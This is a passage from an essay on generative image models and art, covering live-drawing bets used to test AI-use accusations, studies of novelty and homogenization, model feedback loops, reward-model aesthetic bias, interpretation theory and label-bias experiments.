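2. Both sides agree on rules and usually deposit money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the artist's price for a commission.
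3. The artist draws a new picture live. The accuser sets the assignment, often revealing it only once the stream has begun, so that the artist can't prepare a generated picture to copy.
4. Established artists and experienced buyers compare the new drawing with the disputed one and vote on whether the artist used AI for the original.

In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist. In another it was 252 of 287.

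The bet tests whether the artist could have made the disputed picture, not whether the artist did. An artist who can't draw nearly that well will probably be found out. But a skilled artist who used a generator to save time can pass, and an honest one can fail by drawing badly under pressure. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Artists on these streams sometimes avoided ordinary corrections because redrawing a line might look suspicious. Declining the bet is also risky, since many people take refusal as an admission of guilt.

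Accusers win most of the bets. One of the 17 people Shen and colleagues interviewed guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, and another suggested that artists whose work shows no obvious problems are rarely challenged. The interviews can't show how many of the accused were innocent. Only three of the 17 had been accused, and none described a bet that the artist won. The community also has no agreed definition of AI use, with members disagreeing about generated references and poses, for instance. An artist could therefore truthfully deny using AI and still have used it by her accuser's definition.

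An artist who loses a bet can face blacklisting and lost commissions, and a wrongly accused artist has few ways to repair their reputation. One accused artist reported being harassed to the police, who opened a case. Most interviewees still thought the bets were worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent.

Artists now keep sketches and files they would once have thrown away. A sudden change of style can arouse suspicion of AI use, which gives them a reason not to experiment. *AI art is making artists embrace something digital art spent years avoiding* (Dean, 2026) reports that digital artists are deliberately bringing back visible flaws. Flaws are unlikely to serve as proof of human work for long, since users can ask a generator for them too.

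### Artists who choose generators

Some artists use generators without pressure from a boss or client. By 2025, P14, the hobbyist who had worried about her signature, had settled on a four-step method. She always draws the sketch by hand, then has a generator lay in the base colors, because coloring was where she "always got stuck forever". She then fixes everything that looks wrong and does the last pass and all the details herself. She said this was the only way she could feel that the drawing was still hers.

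P14 does three of the four steps herself, but that doesn't make three quarters of the picture hers, since color can set the whole mood. She sees the generated colors while she can still change them, though, so she has approved any that remain. She has also delegated the base colors, which she found tedious, and kept the parts she cares about, which seems a sensible use of any tool. The generator removes an obstacle to making the pictures she wants, so it would be odd to call this a loss of agency.

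Other artists value generators for what a person wouldn't draw. Some participants in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, most of whom were critical of AI as a replacement for artists, liked the surreal and inhuman look that generated images can have. They see this strangeness as something to work with, and more realistic generators offer less of it. The Costa Rican artist Allanweird goes further and credits a ChatGPT persona called Rocket as his art partner. When the journalist Adam Schrader asked about this for *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit* (2026), the chatbot replied that the byline could mislead people.

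### When choosing is a fuller role

An illustrator who has decided that a cover picture of a lighthouse should be about waiting can generate thirty skies in less time than it takes to paint one. This lets her compare moods she would never have had time to try. Choosing among the skies adds to her work because she still decides what the picture is about, and she can repaint the one she picks or reject all thirty and paint her own.

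Suppose instead that the publisher sends her thirty generated covers, asks which is best, and pays her to repair the door on that one. She may look just as carefully, but she only selects and repairs, while the client and the generator do the rest of what used to be her job. Somebody else has decided that the cover shows a lighthouse, and nobody has asked whether it should show a laid table with one chair.

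The work left to illustrators, choosing among pictures, is also hard to sell. In Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, artists were no better than laypeople at choosing among four nearly identical pictures, so a publisher could reasonably make such choices itself. Illustrators have largely learned to judge pictures by drawing, and those who only select get less of that practice.

Artists can use the same software for both kinds of job. P14 can do only the first kind because nobody is paying her, but an illustrator who needs the publisher's fee may have to accept the second.

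## Whether generated pictures grow more alike, and who sets their taste

An illustrator who generates thirty skies for one cover has more ideas to compare than she used to. If thousands of illustrators do this with the same generator, their covers may still start to look alike. Whether that makes the covers less original depends on the meaning of the word, which people use for at least three different things:

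- **Novelty** is how much one picture differs from pictures that already exist.
- **Variety** is how much the pictures in a group differ from one another.
- **Departure from prevailing taste** is how much a picture differs from what most people currently like.

Suppose every cover for a book about the sea has so far shown a lighthouse from the land. Ten publishers ask the same generator for something fresh, and each gets a lighthouse seen from underwater. Each cover is novel, but there is almost no variety among the ten. If readers love them, the covers don't depart from prevailing taste either. A murky, crooked snapshot of a lighthouse departs from that taste but isn't novel, because people's phones are full of such snapshots.

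### Artists who adopted generators

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million works by over 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of the artists had posted work that they labeled as AI-generated or shared in a community for AI art. Zhou and Lee used difference-in-differences to compare these adopters with other artists before and after each adopter's first generated picture.

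Adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started and 15 in the next. Their output then settled at a lower level, still higher than before adoption. Other members also marked their pictures as favorites more often, in about 2% of views before adoption and about 3% six months later.

To measure novelty of content, Zhou and Lee had software write a short description of each picture, turned the description into a list of numbers, and calculated its distance from the descriptions of earlier pictures. They measured visual novelty similarly, but from the picture itself. The average content novelty of adopters' work fell relative to that of other artists. Its peak rose, but the rise was only marginally significant. Average and peak visual novelty both fell. Adopters seem to have tried some unusual subjects but depicted them in increasingly familiar styles.

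Higher output could explain why peak content novelty rose while average content novelty fell. An artist who used to post 10 pictures a month, 2 of them highly novel, might now post 20, 3 of them highly novel. The share of highly novel pictures would fall from 20% to 15%, but her most unusual picture would probably be more unusual than before because she made more attempts.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) later tested this explanation in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a study of 31,076 digital artists. They treated each picture's content as a point in space and drew the tightest envelope without dents (a convex hull) around all the points. A picture at a corner of the envelope is a frontier work, because no blend of the other pictures' content would reach it. After a new version of Stable Diffusion came out in October 2022, the envelope around AI-assisted artists' work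 grew faster and had more corners than the one around similar artists' work.

Zhou and colleagues then recalculated the results as if both groups had made the same number of pictures. On that basis, the AI-assisted artists had about 2.1% fewer frontier works than the others, instead of about 2.2% more. The researchers found no sign that working with a generator helped artists find new ideas, except by letting them make more pictures.

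However, more people contributed frontier works. The top 10% of AI-assisted contributors made nearly 35% of their group's frontier works before the generators arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't adopt AI, the top 10%'s share stayed above 30%.

Most people on this site are hobbyists, so professionals may behave differently. The envelope also misses an important kind of originality. Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art might not count as a frontier work, because a combination of two familiar things can lie well inside the envelope.

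### How variety can rise before it falls

These results may seem to conflict with those from the stock-image marketplace, where new pictures moved slightly further from the average of the older ones after generated pictures arrived. But generated pictures can be unlike older photographs and still be very like one another. A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, makes this easier to see. If a share *x* of people use the same AI system, the variety of everyone's work together is

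$$V(x)=(1-x)^2\,V_H+x^2\,V_G+2x(1-x)\,D$$

The formula is based on drawing two works at random. The average difference between them is *V_H* if both were made without AI, *V_G* if both were made with it, and *D* if one was made each way.

If *V_H* is 0.5, *V_G* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.6, variety starts at 0.5, rises to 0.525 when a quarter of people use AI, returns to 0.5 when half do, and falls to 0.3 when everyone does. A market could therefore gain variety from the first generated pictures and lose it later. This might explain the stock-image result, but nobody has estimated these three numbers for that market.

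Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula's components on short stories and scientific hypotheses, not pictures. In their experiments, variety generally fell as more people used AI, with little initial rise. It fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. People who wrote the draft themselves or edited the AI's draft preserved more variety, but less than people who worked alone.

### Fixation and what remains afterwards

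Generators can also influence pictures that people draw by hand. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot. All first saw an example character with 14 distinctive features. Twenty then worked unaided, twenty could use Google's image search, and twenty could use Midjourney.

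The researchers measured fixation, or sticking to an example, by counting how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch. Based on their estimates, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the features when people worked unaided, 33% when they had image search and 35% when they had Midjourney. Most of the increase seen with Midjourney also occurred with ordinary image search, and the difference between the two tools is too small to be sure of.

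Sketches by the Midjourney group were also slightly less original, meaning that more of the other participants had the same type of idea. But people with image search produced fewer sketches, and fewer types of sketch, than the Midjourney group. Looking at other pictures, wherever they come from, may take up time and narrow people's ideas.

The kind of picture may matter too. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper about a design tool, notes that people found an earlier system with an image generator more inspiring than search tools, though they rated its ideas as less valuable. Inkspire shows designers rough versions of generated pictures because polished ones could be more likely to cause fixation.

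There is some evidence that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), people who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks came back 30 days later and worked without it. They were no longer more creative than the comparison group, but their ideas were still more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also found that people who had received strategies for generating ideas produced less diverse ideas during and after help from a language model.

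Both of these experiments used text, as does most research on this question, according to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites built with AI. A meta-analysis of 19 studies by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer did include visual art. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they found more sameness among people who used AI, especially when the task was to find solutions to a defined problem. Only a few studies provided evidence that this sameness lasts, so it's too early to say that using Midjourney for a month changes how an illustrator draws without it.

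### When one model draws and another describes

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, removed people from the process altogether. One model acted as the artist and another as the interpreter:

1. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt.
2. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, described the result in at most 50 words.
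3. The description became the next prompt, and the cycle repeated 100 times.

The researchers used 100 starting prompts, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They ran each prompt at seven settings for how much randomness went into the descriptions, making 700 runs in all.

In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Milton describes a run that started with a prompt about a Prime Minister poring over strategy documents and trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint. The 34th showed a classical library, and the 100th showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

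A plausible explanation is that each round loses some details and replaces them with typical ones. A picture of a man in a suit can't show that the peace deal is fragile, so the description probably leaves this out. If the generator then adds bookshelves, the next description may mention them, and after a few more rounds the room is more prominent than the man. Neither model has access to the original prompt, so they can't use it to restore lost details, such as the man being the Prime Minister.

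Hintze and colleagues grouped the 700 final descriptions by similarity and found that, by a common rule of thumb, 12 groups were enough. The groups included gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial rooms and lighthouses in storms. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music".

The count of 12 groups is approximate. When the researchers analyzed each randomness setting separately, the same method gave between 14 and 20 groups. Some of the 12 are also broad, such as one that combines landscapes with animals. The software that sorts the descriptions puts every run into one of the 12 groups, so the fact that all 700 fit is not by itself evidence of convergence. The better evidence is that runs with very different starting prompts ended with similar pictures.

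The pictures also converged on generic motifs with other models, when the researchers paired four generators with four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting prompts. The choice of describer accounted for about 13.6% of the variation in how much a description changed between rounds, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. This suggests that the describer matters more than the generator, though the comparison was likely to favor the describer because the researchers measured change in the descriptions it writes.

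In some runs of 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but occasionally switched to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. The researchers didn't analyze these longer runs systematically, so they can't say whether any motif is permanent.

Stories and pictures drift in a similar way when people copy them from one another. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in 1932, each person reproduced the previous person's version from memory, and the results moved towards what was already familiar to them. Some of the convergence in the loop may therefore come from repeated copying, whether by people or models, while the models' training images help determine what the pictures converge on.

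The loop is a poor model of ordinary use. A publisher who asked for a Prime Minister and got a library would notice, and would change the prompt or give up. The 50-word limit also forces each description to leave out a lot, whereas current generators accept far longer prompts. The loop shows where these models drift when nobody has an aim, but most users have at least a vague aim. Even a little human input can matter. In Rondini and colleagues' experiment, people rated generated pictures as more creative when the prompt included a participant's idea.

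The result matters more when software does several of the jobs in a row. Some developers use models to caption training images, expand users' prompts and check the finished pictures, and a detail that one model drops may not return. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) connects the experiment to the worry that AI will increasingly train on its own output. The experiment didn't test that related risk, because its models weren't trained between rounds.

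### How ratings become a taste

A user who has no particular style in mind gets whatever the generator tends to produce, and the reward model has a large influence on that. Many reward models learn from comparisons. Raters see two pictures made for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each picture a score *r* that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

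If picture A scores 2 points higher than picture B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 5 is meaningful only when compared with another picture's score.

Developers then tune the generator to produce pictures with higher scores. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, since a generator that only pursued the score might make the same picture every time. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

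$$p_{\text{tuned}}(\text{picture})\propto p_{\text{original}}(\text{picture})\times e^{r/\beta}$$

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. A small *β* lets the scores change the generator a lot.

This can turn a mild preference into a near-uniform result. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a sunlit lighthouse to a foggy one, and the original generator makes equal numbers of each. The sunlit picture scores about 0.41 higher. If *β* is 1, the tuned generator makes the sunlit one 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If *β* is 0.1, it makes the sunlit one about 98% of the time, and the 40% of people who prefer fog rarely see a foggy one unless they ask for it.

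### Asking for ugly, dim or sad pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that developers have tuned some generators so strongly towards general appeal that the generators override users' requests. Their best-known example is Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which scored 5.23 on HPSv3, a recent reward model, while polished AI pictures often score 10 to 15.

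This striking comparison is weak evidence. Scores for different subjects and prompts aren't strictly comparable, and a low score for *The Scream* may be accurate if the reward model predicts which pictures people find attractive, since Munch presumably wasn't trying to make an attractive picture. The more important question is what happens when someone requests an unattractive picture and gets one.

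To test this, Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or gloomy emotions. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption. A language model, whose judgments agreed well with people's, then decided which picture fitted the altered caption better.

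DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux tuned heavily for general appeal, did badly. Only about 36% of the time did its picture for the altered request fit that request better than its ordinary picture did. In a separate test, the researchers asked for faces with particular emotions and had matching software score how well each face showed the emotion, from 0 to 1:

| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
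|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev, the less heavily tuned version | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana, from Google | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux got better at happy faces and worse at faces with any other expression. If the publisher asked it for a grieving lighthouse keeper, the keeper might well look content.

The reward models had the same bias. When HPSv3 received the altered request along with both pictures, it gave the higher score to the one that matched the request only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP, a fairly simple model with no training on preferences, scored the matching picture higher 91% of the time, so the training on preferences probably caused the bias.

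Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both against a caption that included the effect, and the clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. This is much better evidence than the score for *The Scream*, because both pictures were scored against the same caption and the one with the higher score lacked the requested effect.

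### Who did the rating

About 89% of the people who rated pictures for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. Raters had to match the choices of professional artists at least 80% of the time on a test, and the developers trained it only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

These rules make sense if disagreement comes from careless rating. But people also disagree because their tastes differ, and unusual pictures are likely to divide them. If half the raters love a cover with a laid table and no lighthouse, and the other half find it baffling, the reward model is trained on neither reaction.

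Averaging causes a similar problem. A picture that five people rate 10 and five rate 1 has the same average as one that all ten rate 5.5. In 2012, the researchers who built AVA, a large collection of rated photographs, found that the photographs people disagreed about tended to be unconventional. They therefore kept every rating for each photograph, not just the average.

AVA later became part of the training data for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which learned only from each picture's average score. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) investigates this program, which scores pictures from 1 to 10 and helped to select the training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. The predictor could therefore influence a generator's taste before any tuning with a reward model.

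About 60% of the pictures the predictor learned from came from AVA, whose ratings were votes on an English-language site for photography competitions. Another 34% were generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the predictor alone and said he had weighted the three collections according to his "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve it.

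Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. They were mostly oil paintings, watercolors and Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient Greek and Roman collections. This may be partly because many objects in those collections are three-dimensional. A photograph of a Greek vase against a plain background could score badly because of the background, so the test can't fully separate a bias against a culture from a bias against that kind of photograph.

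A second test, on the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly avoids this problem because it compares paintings with paintings. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 reached 6.5. Only 1 of 762 by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí. Developers who train a generator only on pictures that reach this threshold will teach it far more about Cortès's style than about Picasso's.

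Taylor and colleagues also found that pictures were more likely than chance to pass the threshold if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men. They connect this to the long habit in Western art of painting women for men to look at. That interpretation is reasonable, but we can't tell from a caption that mentions a woman how the picture shows her.

### Whether users can change the default

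Developers can reply that a default has to please most people, and that anyone who wants something else can ask for it. The first claim is plausible, since raters did prefer the pictures that reward models favor, and a company whose generator produced murky lighthouses by default would probably lose customers. Guo and colleagues object that a majority's taste shouldn't override a minority's explicit requests, but a default doesn't have to override them.

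Whether users can change the default depends on the generator. Nano Banana makes attractive pictures on request, but also ugly or sad ones. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste rather than a general average, followed the altered requests better than any other version of Flux in the study. DanceFlux users often can't get what they ask for. These results suggest that developers can offer a pleasing default without making it hard to override, although some have made it hard.

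The reply is less convincing about variety, because people have to want something different before they can ask for it. A publisher who types "a stone lighthouse on a rocky coast" and likes the sunlit result has no reason to request fog. If thousands of others do the same, readers will see a lot of sunlit lighthouses, even though each publisher could have chosen something else. This matters for collective agency, people's ability to steer their visual culture together.

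Developers could reduce this sameness by varying what people see first. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that people's ideas converge because the AI gives everyone similar suggestions, which it does because of how designers set it up. Nguyen and colleagues found that variety held up better when the suggestions came from a mixture of models and personas and users could discuss their ideas with the AI. Both studies used text, but an image generator could similarly offer the publisher a sunlit lighthouse, a lighthouse in fog and a table laid for dinner.

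## How viewers interpret pictures when the maker is unknown or a machine

If the lighthouse door is open on a cover that the publisher generated from one short prompt, probably nobody decided to open it. This suggests an argument that generated pictures leave viewers nothing to interpret:

1. To interpret a picture is to work out what its maker meant by it.
2. Nobody meant the details of a generated picture.
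3. So there is nothing in the details to interpret.

### Interpretation without the maker

Long before image generators existed, critics disputed whether interpretation is about the maker's intentions, though they mostly discussed literature. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) held that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. Literariness' *Key Theories of Wimsatt and Beardsley* (2018) explains that they asked how a critic could find out what a poet intended. The poem already shows the intention if the poet succeeded, while a diary might reveal an intention that the poet failed to put into the poem. Patterson's *Intention* (1990) adds that they regarded any published text as belonging to the public.

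On this view, readers can interpret the open door without knowing how it got onto the cover. An open door at dusk with nobody in sight suggests that someone has left or is expected, whether the cover was generated or painted.

Wimsatt and Beardsley thought critics shouldn't use a poet's plans as a standard, but this view fits pictures less well than poems. Any competent speaker knows what words mean, whoever wrote them, but no dictionary gives the meaning of an open door in a picture. Irony is also a difficulty, because a sugary sunset behind a lighthouse may be kitsch or a joke about kitsch, and the two can look exactly the same. Wimsatt and Beardsley also accepted that a poem has a "designing intellect" as its cause, so they weren't claiming that a poem doesn't need a designer.

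In *The Death of the Author* (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes quotes a sentence about femininity from a story by Balzac and asks who is speaking. It could be the hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author or the wisdom of the age, and Barthes thinks we can never know. He calls a text "a tissue of quotations", argues that giving it an author limits what it can mean, and replaces the author with the reader.

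Viewers usually check their reading of one detail in a picture against the other details. If a lighthouse's open door suggests that the keeper has just gone out, a lamp burning in the window supports this reading, and cobwebs across the doorway count against it. This check works well when somebody fitted the details to one another. But a generated picture derives from a great many other people's pictures and often has no author to limit its meaning. Its door and lamp may appear together only because doors and lamps often did in the training images.

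Other philosophers, called hypothetical intentionalists, hold that a work means what its audience would most plausibly infer the author meant, given the evidence, even if the real author meant something else. *Five (Six) Theories of Interpretation*, a university course handout, gives Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* as a possible example. Philosophers disagree about whether this approach improves on asking what the author really meant. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* (2025) argues that it does, though perhaps not for questions about what is true within a story. Hulbert, in *In Defence of Moderate Actual Intentionalism*, uses a case from contemporary art to argue that it doesn't.

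How viewers interpret a generated picture depends heavily on which evidence they may use. If they must consider how the picture was made, their best hypothesis about an open door on a cover labeled as AI-generated may be that nobody chose to show it open. A more permissive version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* treats separately, lets viewers imagine an artist who never existed. They can then suppose that this artist had a reason for showing the door open, however the software produced the picture.

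| Theory | What a picture means | The unplanned open door |
|---|---|---|
| Actual intentionalism | What the maker intended | Means nothing |
| Moderate actual intentionalism | In part, what the maker intended and managed to convey | Gets no meaning from an intention |
| Hypothetical intentionalism | What the maker most plausibly meant | May lose its meaning when viewers learn how the picture came about |
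| Hypothetical artist | What an imagined maker would have meant | Can mean that the keeper has just left |
| Value maximization | Whatever makes the picture most rewarding | Can mean that the keeper has just left, if that makes for a better picture |

Only some theories hold that interpreting a picture means working out what its maker meant. But viewers who rely on an imagined artist are pretending, and some will mind when they find out.

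### Whether anyone meant the details

The person who wrote the prompt meant the details they asked for and any they changed when editing, so it is too strong to say that nobody meant the details. If a publisher's employee kept a generated picture for a book because of its open door, readers can sensibly ask why the picture is there. They would be interpreting the employee's choice, much as visitors to an exhibition may wonder why the curator hung two portraits side by side. But the employee may never have looked at the grain of the doorframe, so that detail may not reflect anyone's choice.

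Even details that no user noticed have a human history. Dondero (2025), in *Semiotics of artificial intelligence*, treats large image collections as a store of earlier artists' work, mostly from the Western canon, from which generators such as Midjourney produce new pictures. If a generator adds an unrequested storm to a picture of a lighthouse, a viewer can ask why, and a plausible answer is that painters and photographers have long found lighthouses most interesting in bad weather. Lighthouses in storms were also among the generic pictures that Hintze and colleagues' models drifted towards without human input.

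But this is an interpretation of a habit rather than of a decision. Listeners may be able to tell from a speaker's accent where the speaker grew up, but the accent isn't part of what the speaker is telling them. Similarly, viewers can learn about other pictures of lighthouses from the storm, but not about the novel.

The original argument is therefore wrong, but a weaker version seems right. Generated pictures give viewers plenty to interpret, but no one meant to convey anything by many of the details.

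### Two identical pictures

Suppose the illustrator paints her laid table with one chair, and a generator happens to produce a picture that looks exactly the same. It's not obvious whether the two pictures mean the same thing. In 1981, the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined a similar case, a row of identical red canvases that included one showing the Israelites crossing the Red Sea and another showing a Moscow landscape, called *Red Square*. He argued that appearance alone can't make something the particular artwork it is.

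One reason to think the two tables differ in meaning is that viewers can misread them in different ways. Suppose each table has three plates. In the painting, the third plate is either a clue that the keeper expects two guests or a slip by the illustrator, and a viewer who takes a slip for a clue has misread the picture. In the generated picture, if nobody specified or noticed the number of plates, the third one is neither. Viewers can still make up a good story about it, but they can't be wrong about what someone meant by it.

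The pictures also differ as achievements, since only the illustrator thought of leaving out the lighthouse. People seem to care about a picture's origin even when they can't see any difference. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred works labeled as originals to identical works labeled as forgeries. But a forger has intentions too, so this preference can't depend only on whether somebody intended the details.

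A viewer can reasonably be moved by a generated picture of a table with a single chair, because an empty place at a table can be sad whether or not an artist made the picture. But if nobody chose the single chair, she would be wrong to believe that the picture shows how another person imagines loneliness.

### Reading a story before drawing it

An illustrator has to interpret the story before anyone can interpret her picture. Suppose the novel about the lighthouse keeper contains these two sentences:

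> At six he lit the lamp, came down and laid the table for two. He had burned the other chair in the second winter.

The illustrator has to infer that somebody used to sit there, or that the keeper once hoped somebody would, because the passage doesn't mention loneliness or a second person. She may notice that he burned the chair but kept the plate. She also has to consider why he burned it, since the passage fits both a man who ran out of firewood and a man who lost his temper.

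Then she decides what to show. The burning chair is the most dramatic subject, but a table with two plates and one chair lets readers work out that something has happened. If she includes the keeper, she has to make his face look hopeful, blank or a little mad. The passage doesn't say which, so leaving him out keeps the question open.

She also has to settle details that the author could leave out, such as how the second plate looks, because a picture of the table has to show it. A dusty plate suggests that the keeper puts it out without thinking, while a spotless one suggests that he washes it every day although nobody has eaten from it. The chair can face the empty place or the door. Each choice adds something to the story, and the author may see the sketch and say it's wrong.

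Given the same two sentences, a generator from 2022 would probably not have conveyed the point. It might well have drawn two chairs, because tables laid for two usually have two, and it might have added a fire because of the word "burned".

A current system that has a language model expand the prompt could do much better, because a language model can infer that a table for two with one chair suggests an absence. If the expanded prompt then specifies two plates, one chair and no keeper, the system has done much of what the illustrator did, judging by the result. The system interprets the passage if interpretation only requires working out what a text implies and using this to decide what to show. If interpretation also requires understanding what it's like to wait for someone, then whether the system interprets the passage depends on disputed questions about what language models understand.

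One way to test the more modest ability is to change the passage slightly. If the keeper had lent the other chair to a neighbor, it might come back, so an illustrator might leave a space for it at the table. If he had burned it, she might push that side of the table against the wall. The number of chairs is the same in both versions, so a system that responded only to that number would have no basis for drawing the tables differently. A system that responds to what the passage implies should make changes like these across many new passages.

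Even if a system passed this test, the publisher could end up with a perceptive cover for a novel that nobody involved in the cover had read. People can use generators without this happening. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian who took a job as an illustrator at a publisher and ended up writing prompts and tidying up the results. Someone in that position can still read the story and decide on the single chair, if the publisher gives her the time.

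### The same picture with different labels

Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, said in September 2026 that AI pictures lose their charm beside hand-drawn originals, according to SmarterArticles. The pictures may be less charming in themselves, or people may find them less charming because they know a machine made them. Researchers can isolate the effect of this knowledge by showing people the same picture with different labels.

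Bellaiche and colleagues asked 149 people to rate 30 AI-generated paintings from 1 to 5, after randomly labeling each painting "human-created" or "AI-created" for each person. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, began with a similar experiment, in which 119 people rated 28 pictures. In both experiments, people rated pictures higher when they were labeled as human-made. More than 70% of Horton and colleagues' participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

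The table below gives the human label's advantage as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The two papers appear to measure variation differently, so the middle column gives Bellaiche and colleagues' figures recalculated from their test statistics for comparison with Horton and colleagues'.

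| Rating | Bellaiche and colleagues, as published | The same, recalculated | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.29 | not measured |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.63 | not measured |
| Skill | not measured | not measured | 0.48 |
| Monetary value | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The labels had only a small effect on how much people liked the pictures, but a larger one on how profound, skillful or valuable people found them. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and found a similar pattern. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived features such as color, and on their emotions and enjoyment. It had a moderate effect on their judgments about knowledge and meaning.

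*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychological research, reports that telling non-experts things like what an artist wanted to convey increases their understanding and interest more than their pleasure. Labeling a picture "human" may similarly encourage people to look for a meaning.

A second experiment by Bellaiche and colleagues, with 148 people and the same 30 paintings, supports this explanation. When a painting had the human label, people imagined more of a story in it, felt more emotion, found it more personally meaningful and thought it had taken more effort. After the researchers statistically controlled for these ratings and for how long the paintings seemed to have taken, the human label no longer made paintings seem more profound, and the AI-labeled ones rated slightly higher, by 0.14 points. We would expect this if the label affected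 how profound a painting seemed by changing what people found in it. But participants gave all the ratings together, so the experiment can't show that the story or the emotion came before the judgment of profundity.

Related evidence comes from studies of literary writing. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. In the paper's own experiment, 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the passages were correctly labelled as human or AI, and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. Swapping the labels shifted the choices of 13 language models by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people,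 so using software as the judge doesn't remove the bias.

However, viewers often see a picture on its own, and labels seem to have less effect without a comparison. In another of Horton and colleagues' experiments, some of the 415 participants saw only pictures labeled as AI-made and others saw only unlabeled ones. The AI label still made pictures seem less expensive and less skillful, but it no longer had a significant effect on many other ratings, such as complexity and color. When the researchers showed people two paintings in a row, people rated a second painting labeled as human-made higher if the first was labeled as AI-made than if both were labeled as human-made. The researchers found the same result in a repeat test with 789 people, so human artists may benefit from having their work next to pictures labeled as AI-made.

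Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments present AI as an artist working alone, which isn't how artists generally use it. The results may therefore overstate readers' bias against a cover that an illustrator painted except for a generated sky.

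People don't necessarily prefer human work when pictures are unlabeled. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of artworks, one made by a person and one by DALL-E 2. Participants preferred the generated one more often. A separate group could tell which was which better than chance. The preference depends on which pictures the researchers paired, but it gives reason to doubt that people rate AI-labeled pictures lower simply because generated pictures look worse.

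### The AI Art Turing Test

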